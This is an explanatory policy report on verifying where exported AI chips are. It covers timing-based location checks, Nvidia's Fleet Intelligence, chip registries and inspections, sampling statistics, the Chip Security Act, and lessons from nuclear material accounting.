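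Brass and Aarne estimate that at most several dozen landmarks would cover the world for export controls. Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas would each need only a few, while much of Asia would need roughly one per major city or subregion. They tentatively estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, $1 million would set up 40 servers and run them for about three to 12 years, not counting staff or the work of adding software to the chips.

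The method is weakest near borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the signal's travel time would have to be under a millisecond to show which side the chip was on. Checking that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur rather than China is easier because the two are far apart. The unsigned proposal suggests more landmarks near sensitive borders, possibly combined with authenticated satellite positioning. Brass and Aarne expect location checks to deter most smugglers, but accept that a determined state could sometimes falsify the result.

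### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in and had demonstrated it privately. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, which carried the Reuters story, says customers could install the software as an optional update. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the software would infer a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, the same principle that Brass and Aarne proposed.

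That month Nvidia announced an opt-in monitoring service for owners of large GPU fleets, but presented it mainly as a way to prevent overheating, find failing parts and save power. In May 2026 it made the service, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free.

The customer installs a program called an agent on each machine. According to Nvidia (2026), it records the GPUs' power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, along with the machine's processor, disk and network use. The agent cannot change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

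Fleet Intelligence also runs an attestation every day or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It monitors H100s and H200s without obtaining a signed proof of which chip is answering. Investigators keep finding these two models, among other chips, mentioned in Chinese loan papers and tenders.

Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide to the agent, explains that the agent automatically sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud service from when the operator enrols a machine until the operator unenrols it, so owning a GPU does not by itself send Nvidia any data. The agent also has an offline mode that saves the data to the operator's own files.

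Nvidia's service handles location less directly. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, an operator can give each machine a "compute zone", which may stand for a data centre, state or country. The label is optional, and Nvidia's *Inventory*, a newer guide, says it now comes from the agent on the customer's machine. None of these three guides describes a measurement that would test the label. If an operator moved a server and forgot to update its zone, the dashboard would presumably keep showing the old one. Nvidia could also see the internet address of each connection to its service, but as Lava's survey of exposed GPUs in China showed, an address doesn't establish where the hardware is.

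### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. It already required this of its South-east Asian cloud partners. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

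*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed BIS audits. Nvidia's wording suggests that customers will show BIS the records during an audit, but it doesn't establish that BIS receives the data automatically.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method it would use to verify locations. The method is the most important technical question still open. Audits that rely on timed, signed replies could show that a chip was not in China on a given day, while audits that rely on the compute zone will mostly repeat what the operator entered.

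Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's imports alone, and a very small share of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. The new requirement should increase the number enrolled, but that number doesn't show how many of those GPUs Nvidia has located independently.

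### Participation, privacy and fears of a backdoor

A company that diverts chips has no reason to volunteer them for a location check. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* raised this problem when the service was still optional. The November requirement addresses part of the problem, but covers only neoclouds outside the United States. A foreign university or manufacturer with its own data centre would not have to take part, nor would someone who bought chips on the black market. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

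A missing reply would be more informative if chips were required to answer location checks, just as a missing log would be more informative if inventories were compulsory. Suppose every chip must answer once a month, and only 5% of properly located chips miss a month because they are broken or in storage. If diverted chips never answer, a missed month has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20, which raises a 5% probability of diversion to about 51%. Legislation such as the Chip Security Act is intended to make location checks compulsory.

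Some sellers may accept the checks if they make exporting easier. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US export rules would delay honest customers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get approval for GPUs.

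Chips that are switched off can't answer. The unsigned proposal would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that a verifier could tell which silences had been explained. These reports could be false, however. If 20 of the 800 chips near Kuala Lumpur stop answering and the operator says they are in a storeroom, someone should visit the storeroom or ask the operator to switch them on.

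Repeated measurements won't prevent every false alarm. The unsigned proposal would compare readings over hours or days and flag a chip only if it looked suspicious consistently. This works for temporary congestion, but it won't help a data centre whose internet provider always sends traffic through another country. All 800 chips would probably fail every time because they share the same connection, so their failures would be a single piece of evidence about the route rather than independent evidence that each chip had been diverted. The proposal would also have verifiers trace the route and consult the internet provider, and a landmark with a more direct connection to the site could settle whether the chips had been diverted.

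Privacy concerns depend a lot on what the system collects. A basic location check needs only the chip's identity, a signature and a time, and it may place the chip only within a few hundred kilometres. Brass and Aarne describe it as a way for owners to prove a claim about their chips, not a tool for invasive monitoring. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including utilisation and network data that could reveal when a cloud company is busy, and perhaps something about its customers' work. The agent's published source code lets outsiders check what it sends, but not what happens to the data after it reaches Nvidia. A regulator concerned only with location could avoid much of this privacy risk by keeping the timed replies separate from the performance data.

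The strongest political resistance comes from the fear that a chip that can report its location could also be controlled remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (TRT World, 2025) reported that the location feature was also drawing scrutiny in Beijing. Nvidia opposes kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and argued in August 2025 that they would give hackers a way into the chip (*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

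A location check doesn't need a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a number. Nvidia says its monitoring software can't change how a GPU works, and Tom's Hardware concluded that the company couldn't use it to switch off chips it found in China. The fear of a kill switch still has some basis, because Brass and Aarne, as well as the unsigned proposal, discuss chips that would slow down or stop if they failed a location check. A bad internet route could then shut down a lawful data centre, and the proposal accepts that the checks should be thoroughly tested before anyone adds such a feature. Keeping location checks separate from any shutdown feature would leave an investigator with nearly all the evidence and remove the most dangerous consequence of a false alarm.

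### Why checks need to start early

A saved location check can be useful for years. The record should include the challenge, the signed reply, both clock readings, the landmark's position and the signing time that the verifier assumed. Someone who later doubts the assumptions can recalculate the distance limit with a different signal speed or signing time. As with old attestations, the record is more convincing if someone other than the owner kept it.

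Suppose a landmark challenges a GPU near Kuala Lumpur every six hours throughout 2027, and every reply places the GPU within 400 km of the landmark. In 2029 an informant claims that the GPU spent June 2027 working in Shenzhen. The archived replies rule this out, because six hours is too short to move the GPU to Shenzhen and back. If the archive had a three-week gap in June, the GPU could have been in Shenzhen during the gap.

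Fleet Intelligence is not yet set up to be that kind of archive. It keeps data for 365 days by default, though customers can change this, so an investigator who asked in 2029 about June 2027 might find the data gone. Even complete telemetry would be much weaker evidence of location than an archive of timed replies if its only record of location was the operator's own label.

Timing checks that begin now can't recover a chip's earlier locations, because a landmark had to send the chip a challenge and time its reply at the time. For those earlier years, investigators still have to rely on invoices, repair files and operating logs.

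## Registries, inspections and laws that would fill the gaps

Governments and researchers have proposed ways to create records specifically to trace chips, including registries, regular inspections and a legal duty to show that exported chips are where they should be. The schemes differ in who keeps the record, what makes someone update it, and how they cover the millions of chips sold before the scheme began.

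### A registry from factory to scrap

A chip registry would hold one entry for each chip. The chipmaker would open the entry at the factory, and the registrar would close it on proof that the chip had been destroyed. Each sale, export, installation, repair or resale would add a line. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews international proposals, including a registry, and describes them as still concepts or in early negotiation.

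A registry works best if both parties to a handover have to report it. Suppose a supplier registers the sale of 1,000 chips to the operator near Kuala Lumpur, and the operator must confirm each serial number on arrival. If it confirms only 800, the registry shows 200 unconfirmed chips within weeks, when the carrier still has its waybills and the warehouse staff still remember the delivery. If only the operator had to report, nothing in the registry would contradict its list of 800.

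A registry needs more than reports of events, because if nobody reports a resale, it will keep showing the old owner, and a diverted chip will look the same as one that never moved. Entries therefore also need to expire. If owners had to confirm every chip once a year, an unconfirmed chip would be listed as unaccounted for after 12 months at most.

Repair shops would also have to report when they move a GPU package to another board, so that the entry keeps matching the hardware.

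No scheme in force or before the US Congress goes this far. The table compares the nearest equivalents with the inspections Scher and Thiergart propose for a treaty. Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of this year's defence legislation.

| Scheme | Who keeps the record | What triggers an update | Chips sold before it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports under the November 2026 export rule | BIS | New deliveries to US-headquartered buyers in five countries | Left out |
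| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia | Software on the machine reports automatically | Owners can enrol them, but only Blackwell and newer chips give a signed reply |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Commerce Department, if it decides to keep one | Not specified; a later rule may require reports of failed checks | The department may verify them |
| Inspections under a treaty | International inspectors | Inspections and camera footage | States declare them and inspectors count them |

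The last column matters most for the next few years, because old chips will outnumber registered ones for a long time. One way to register old chips is to wait until each one next changes hands. If a random 20% of chips change hands each year, only about half will be registered after three years, and a chip that stays with one owner will never be registered.

Setting a deadline for declaring every chip is faster. It would establish where the declared chips are now, but not where they have been. The registrar could then compare the declarations with the chipmakers' sales ledgers. Any chip that appears in a ledger but that nobody has declared or credibly explained would be part of the unaccounted-for balance. This would give investigators a list of serial numbers to look for, which they don't have today.

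### Seals, cameras and enclosures

Under Scher and Thiergart's low-tech approach, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. Governments could begin immediately because the method needs no new hardware, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be politically difficult.

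Cameras cover the time between inspections. Footage of every exit for six months could show that no pallets left, even if nobody checked a serial number in that time. Footage is less useful for identifying what did leave, because a sealed box might hold GPUs or spare fans.

A seal does a similar job for equipment that should stay closed. Suppose inspectors check 200 crated GPUs in March, seal the crates, and find the seals intact in September. If the seals are hard to copy or reapply, this is good evidence that the GPUs stayed inside, even if the inspectors don't know what happened in the storeroom in between. But if they seal a crate without opening it first, an intact seal is only evidence that the contents haven't changed, not of what they are.

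Seals are less convenient on working servers. If a hall has 10,000 GPUs and 3% need attention each year, technicians will open a sealed server almost every day. They need to record the time, the reason and the serial numbers before and after each opening. Otherwise, inspectors will return to find hundreds of seals broken for ordinary reasons and will have no quick way to pick out a suspicious one.

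Some designs put the seal around the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that holds a secure processor beside the AI chip and destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Ansari argues for a lower standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This seems sensible, since no enclosure is likely to withstand a determined state indefinitely. It also avoids destroying a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars because of a false alarm. However, it requires continued inspections to find the evidence.

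### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to check every chip. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them, or 1%, are absent. If the inspectors choose n chips at random from the list, the chance of finding at least one absence is approximately

1 − (1 − share absent)ⁿ

If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance (roughly 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of discovering that at least one is gone. If all 300 are present, the inspectors can't conclude that nothing is missing, but this result is about 21 times as likely if all 10,000 chips are there as it is if 100 are missing.

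| Chips declared | Chips absent | Chance that 300 checks find an absence | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3% | About 29,500 |

The fourth row makes sampling look easier than it is. Detecting a 1% shortfall in either fleet takes about 300 checks, but 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough to matter under any agreement researchers have proposed. A treaty should therefore set the number of missing chips that inspectors must be able to detect, and work out the sample size from that.

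Honest operators also have absent chips. If 3% of the 10,000 chips leave for repair each year and each is gone for a month, about 25 will be absent on any given day. A random sample of 300 would then find at least one absence about 53% of the time, even though nothing was wrong. The remedy is to have the operator list all absent chips, with reasons, before the inspectors choose their sample. Any absence the operator didn't list is then a real discrepancy, and the inspectors can check the listed ones against the repairer's records.

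Inspection dates should also be random. If a group of chips is away from the site for one month of the year, a visit on a random day has a one-in-twelve chance of happening while they are gone. The chance that at least one visit falls in that month is 29% with four visits and 65% with twelve. These figures assume that the operator doesn't know the dates in advance.

### Why sampling cannot find undeclared chips

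All these calculations start from the operator's list. A chip that isn't on the list can't be sampled, however many chips the inspectors check. Checking all 800 declared chips near Kuala Lumpur would therefore reveal nothing about the 200 undeclared ones.

Inspectors can do much better by sampling from the supplier's ledger. If they ask to see 15 chips chosen at random from the 1,000 serial numbers that the supplier sold to this operator, they have about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 200 missing chips. Those 15 checks are more useful than 800 checks against a list that omits the missing chips. This method covers only chips in that supplier's ledger, so it would not detect chips bought through an unknown broker.

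Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips from the factory and searching for secret data centres. They prefer tracking because covert sites may be hard to detect, whereas the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues against relying on declared sites because an early nuclear inspection system that concentrated on them repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

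### Who inspects chips today

BIS can send an officer to see whether an exported item has arrived and whether the recipient is using it as the licence allows. These end-use checks usually depend on the cooperation of the recipient and its government, so they give BIS much less power than a treaty inspector would have.

Sellers carry out inspections too. A seller can end sales to a customer that blocks an inspection, as Nvidia says it did with Megaspeed, but it can't force the customer to let it into a data centre. Suspects have also allegedly deceived some company inspectors.

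More rules would not automatically produce more inspectors. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to carry out the Act, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That covers writing regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The estimate doesn't mention visits to data centres. To count chips abroad, BIS would probably need a larger budget or have to rely on private auditors.

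### Layers for an international agreement

A treaty between rival states needs more than inspections, because each side has to assume that the other could defeat any single method. Baker, Kulp and colleagues' 2025 report therefore proposes six layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. Layers that share a weakness protect much less, since two checks that rely on the chip's private key, for example, could both fail if someone extracted the key.

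In Baker's 2023 design, chips would carry built-in mechanisms for checking how they are used, and inspectors would verify that those mechanisms were present and intact. He thinks at least three layers of defence are possible, and he roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. That estimate assumes the rules apply only to large-scale AI development in data centres. It also excludes the cost of developing privacy-preserving ways to inspect a chip, which don't yet exist in usable form.

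Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", which helps in judging which layers a government could use soon. The table gives his ratings for five ways to monitor how chips are used.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Don't cover chips that owners run for themselves |
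| Software that recognises AI training from operating data | Currently deployable with cooperative operators | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work between providers |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Counters on the chip that record how much computing it does | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

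The ratings come from a review of published work, so they are only as reliable as the claims in it, although Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. In the research behind the second row, for example, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators weren't trying to hide anything.

Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms most important to a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make the mechanisms harder to impose.

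Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can begin next month. Baker similarly recommends starting with a limited system that has the legal powers to expand, noting that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. This advice is especially good for tracing chips, because a crude count made in 2027 will be more useful in 2032 than a perfect counter that arrives in 2031 with no earlier data.

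### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act covers exports rather than treaties. Its main House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which he proposed in June as an addition to the House defence bill. The final wording may differ.

Under that text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that the department names. The department could accept:

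- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the department considers reliable
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

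The "attestations" in the text are companies' own statements, not signed replies from chips. A US company that gives one has to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A US cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia might be able to certify this, but a server maker that sells to a Malaysian reseller probably couldn't.

These options would leave very different evidence. Requirements may vary by region and company, so an investigator in 2030 might find four timed replies a day for one chip and two inventories a year for another. Inventories that gave only totals would not show that the same chips were there both times. The department could fix much of this by requiring serial numbers in every audit, whichever mechanism an exporter uses.

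The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to the chip, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. It exempts chips inside the United States and products neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and the department's existing powers had not dealt with foreign rivals' chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

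If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the department would have to give Congress a first assessment by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The final rule would be due at the end of 2027. A second assessment, due by the end of 2028, would cover stronger mechanisms, which might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

Duties to report suspected diversion weakened during drafting. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required a licence holder to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under Huizenga's later text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a mechanism has failed to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

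The later version has the better trigger because a failed check can be observed, so nobody has to judge whether a rumour is credible. But it would help only if the department chose to require reporting. It could also produce many false alarms, since poor internet routes can make properly located chips fail a timing check.

The main requirement would apply to chips already abroad only when someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country. An H100 that has stayed with one owner in Malaysia since 2024, for example, would not need a mechanism. The department could still verify that chip's owner and location, and could keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip, but it would not be required to do either. It could also demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing a chip that "is being exported", though lawyers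 might dispute whether that wording covers an owner who bought the chip years ago.

This is probably the Act's largest gap for establishing a chip's past. The department could narrow it without new technology by auditing old chips and adding their serial numbers to the record.

### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the action record in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day, but the official record of a counted vote is more reliable.

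Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for the last half century. The House passed its version by 219 to 206 on 22 July, as MeriTalk reports in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version lacked comparable chip restrictions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

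Accounts differ on whether the Senate version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related bills. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that it already did. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described all three as under consideration. The Senate had not begun debating its defence bill in July, after a vote to start failed, so the first report may refer to a draft still under negotiation.

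Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three bills in the final defence package. People familiar with the talks said he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that the bills had changed very little. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but on 4 December the final text was still unpublished and Congress had not yet voted on it.

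### The case for and against the Act

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue mainly that the United States should not export advanced chips without knowing where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says exporters need confidence that the chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga presents the bill as a way to scale up good security practice. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip to carry a tag that reveals which country it goes to. The bill's June text would not guarantee that, because an exporter could qualify with audits alone.

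The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

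Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a sponsor of the bill. Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement makes his account more believable, but doesn't prove that the company can reliably detect diversion. Calling the whole Act "infeasible" is hard to defend, because auditors have long counted equipment and the bill would accept their counts.

Cost is a more serious objection. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the writer recalls voting in Congress in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that the three chip bills would similarly add cost and uncertainty, and drive customers to Chinese suppliers. As evidence of the competition, he says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year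 earlier.

The satellite case is a fair warning about export rules in general but a weaker argument against this bill. A customer in Malaysia could still buy Nvidia chips but would have to accept an audit or a location check. The Huawei figures are for sales inside China, where American controls already limit Nvidia, so they don't show how buyers elsewhere would react to verification. The June text also asks the department to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. If that led to faster approvals, some customers might prefer chips whose location can be verified.

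Nobody has published a good estimate of what the Act would cost industry. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act's "private-sector mandate" to cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only the cost of supplying information for companies without a licence. Conditions attached to an export licence don't count as mandates under the budget rules, so the figure leaves out most of the cost of audits and location checks. The office also expects BIS to deny more licences, which could cost exporters more than the checks.

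Other critics want a stronger law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first point is sound because inspections at fixed intervals are periodic without being random. The department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits. The July 2025 draft extended a deadline from 180 days to one year. The year is a maximum, so the department could act sooner, but it would then have less time to test the checks before relying on them.

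### Rewards for people who report diversion

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would help find chips that appear on no list by rewarding people who report breaches of the export controls. The Senate passed it in May 2026. An employee who packed the servers or set up an undeclared data hall may have information that no registry contains. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedents.

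An undeclared site is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If 20 people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The real chance could be much lower, because colleagues who fear the same employer don't decide independently. A large reward could raise it.

Tips can be mistaken or malicious, and a reward may attract false tips as well as true ones. Tips mainly help investigators decide where to look. A photograph of a board's serial number would let them ask Nvidia who first bought the GPU, and an address would let them request a search or the site's electricity records.

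## Combining partial evidence into a finding

A missing log, a worn chip and an informant's tip may each raise suspicion without proving anything. Investigators usually have to combine several such pieces of evidence, and a count is the best place to start because it shows how much they have to explain.

### A balance that does not close

Suppose a supplier's books show 10,000 AI chips sold to one operator over two years. Inspectors find 9,200 of them and match the serial numbers. The operator has certificates, also with serial numbers, for 350 scrapped chips. It says it threw away other broken chips without keeping papers. Investigators estimate from failure rates that there were about 200 of these, with a standard deviation of 80. The unaccounted-for balance is

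10,000 − 9,200 − 350 − 200 = 250

The gap of 250 is about three standard deviations (250 / 80) from zero. If chance variation in the number of discarded chips were the only uncertainty, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 times, so something is missing from the account.

A diverted shipment is only one possible explanation for the gap of 250 chips. The supplier may have recorded 250 warranty replacements as new sales without subtracting the returned chips. The inspectors may have overlooked a storeroom, a thief may have taken a pallet, or the operator may have lost the invoice for a lawful sale.

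The gap somewhat raises the probability of diversion, because diversion nearly always leaves a gap, while honest operators' records often add up. If 40% of honest operators with equally poor paperwork would show a gap this large, the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, which raises a 5% prior probability of diversion to about 12%.

The standard deviation of 80 is the least reliable number in the sum. It covers chance variation around an assumed discard rate of 1% a year, but not the possibility that the rate is wrong. At 2.25% a year, the operator would have thrown away 450 chips and the gap would disappear, and published failure rates for GPUs differ by much more than that. Other terms may be uncertain too. If the inspectors had estimated the 9,200 from a sample, with a standard deviation of 60, the combined standard deviation would be √(80² + 60²) = 100, and the gap would shrink to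 2.5 standard deviations.

Nuclear inspectors call this kind of gap "material unaccounted for". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the inventory at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the inventory at the end. For the operator above, these are 0, 10,000, 550 and 9,200. A plant that processes uranium as a gas or powder should expect a result other than zero, because its measurements are never exact. For countable items the result should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should investigate.

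Because chips can be counted individually, the uncertainty of 80 comes entirely from missing paperwork, and a list of the discarded chips' serial numbers would remove it. For now, investigators have 450 serial numbers that are neither present nor certified as scrapped. They can't tell which 200 or so of these chips were discarded, but they can look for all 450. Finding one at a repair shop in Shenzhen would be far better evidence of diversion than the balance is. The operator's account would become more believable if several turned up at a local recycler.

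Errors can also hide a gap. If inspectors counted the same 100 chips in two different halls, the true balance would be 350. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, may send inspectors to two or more facilities at about the same time so that they don't count the same material twice, according to its glossary.

### How South Africa's gap closed

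South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material. The IAEA's member states then asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete. Enrichment plants increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team compared the amount of uranium-235 that had entered two such plants with the amount that had left them.

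South Africa first offered the operating records of its closed pilot plant. The team found these insufficient and obtained accounting records, data on imports and the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Many records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years. The team made random checks across the whole set and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. It also analysed samples and visited places that were not on South Africa's list.

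Neither plant's material balance closed. The pilot plant had measured its enriched uranium carefully, but had no formal programme for measuring the leftover depleted uranium because its managers thought that material had little financial value. The operator with 10,000 chips has the same problem, since people keep worse records of what they throw away than of what they can sell. The team found "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete, which is a weaker claim than saying it was complete.

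By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The team had reviewed thousands of records again with the plant's staff, focusing on particular periods of operation and shutdown. Technical reports described chemical losses specific to the plant. These explanations substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, and the team judged the rest to be within normal uncertainty. It left the other plant's discrepancy for later because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

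The team also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declaration. This second test was useful because it didn't depend on the poorly measured leftovers. But it wasn't fully independent, because both calculations used the plant's own operating records.

On 24 March 1993, while two members of the team were in the country, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. South Africa had completed six and started a seventh, then melted down the uranium and returned it to civilian control days before the inspection agreement took effect. It therefore included the uranium in its declared inventory without disclosing what the uranium had been used for. In 1992 the team had visited a site in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. The team's report did not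 mention the two shafts that South Africa had dug for tests in the 1970s before abandoning the site.

An operator could likewise present every chip it bought, all with matching serial numbers, without disclosing that a prohibited customer had used them for a year.

### What exposed North Korea's discrepancy

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. It said it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams of it, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). Extraction also leaves radioactive waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have matching compositions, so inspectors sampled both.

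The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that North Korea's plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The waste indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium indicated that it had waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several rounds of extraction instead of one, but they could not establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

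Without finding any hidden plutonium, the inspectors had shown that two things North Korea itself gave them could not both fit its account. Investigators can make similar comparisons with chips, for example by checking an operator's job records against its electricity use.

Satellite images supplied by the United States then showed what looked like two undisclosed waste stores. The samples had indicated that waste was missing, and the images showed where it might be, though not what was inside the stores. Together, they gave the inspectors good reason to take samples at those two sites. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. The inspectors had meanwhile visited another suspected site and dropped it from the inquiry after concluding that it was unrelated to nuclear work.

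### Reading a reactor's past from its parts

If the records are unreliable, physical evidence may show how much a plant produced. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed a way to do this for plutonium:

1. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium absorbs neutrons, at a rate of about one gram per megawatt-day of operation.
2. Some neutrons instead hit permanent parts of the reactor, such as its graphite core, and turn traces of calcium and nickel into the radioactive isotopes calcium-41 and nickel-59.
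3. These isotopes decay so slowly that nearly all of them are still there decades later.
4. An inspector measures their concentration at several points and calculates how many neutrons passed through.
5. A model of the reactor converts that number into an estimate of the plutonium it made.

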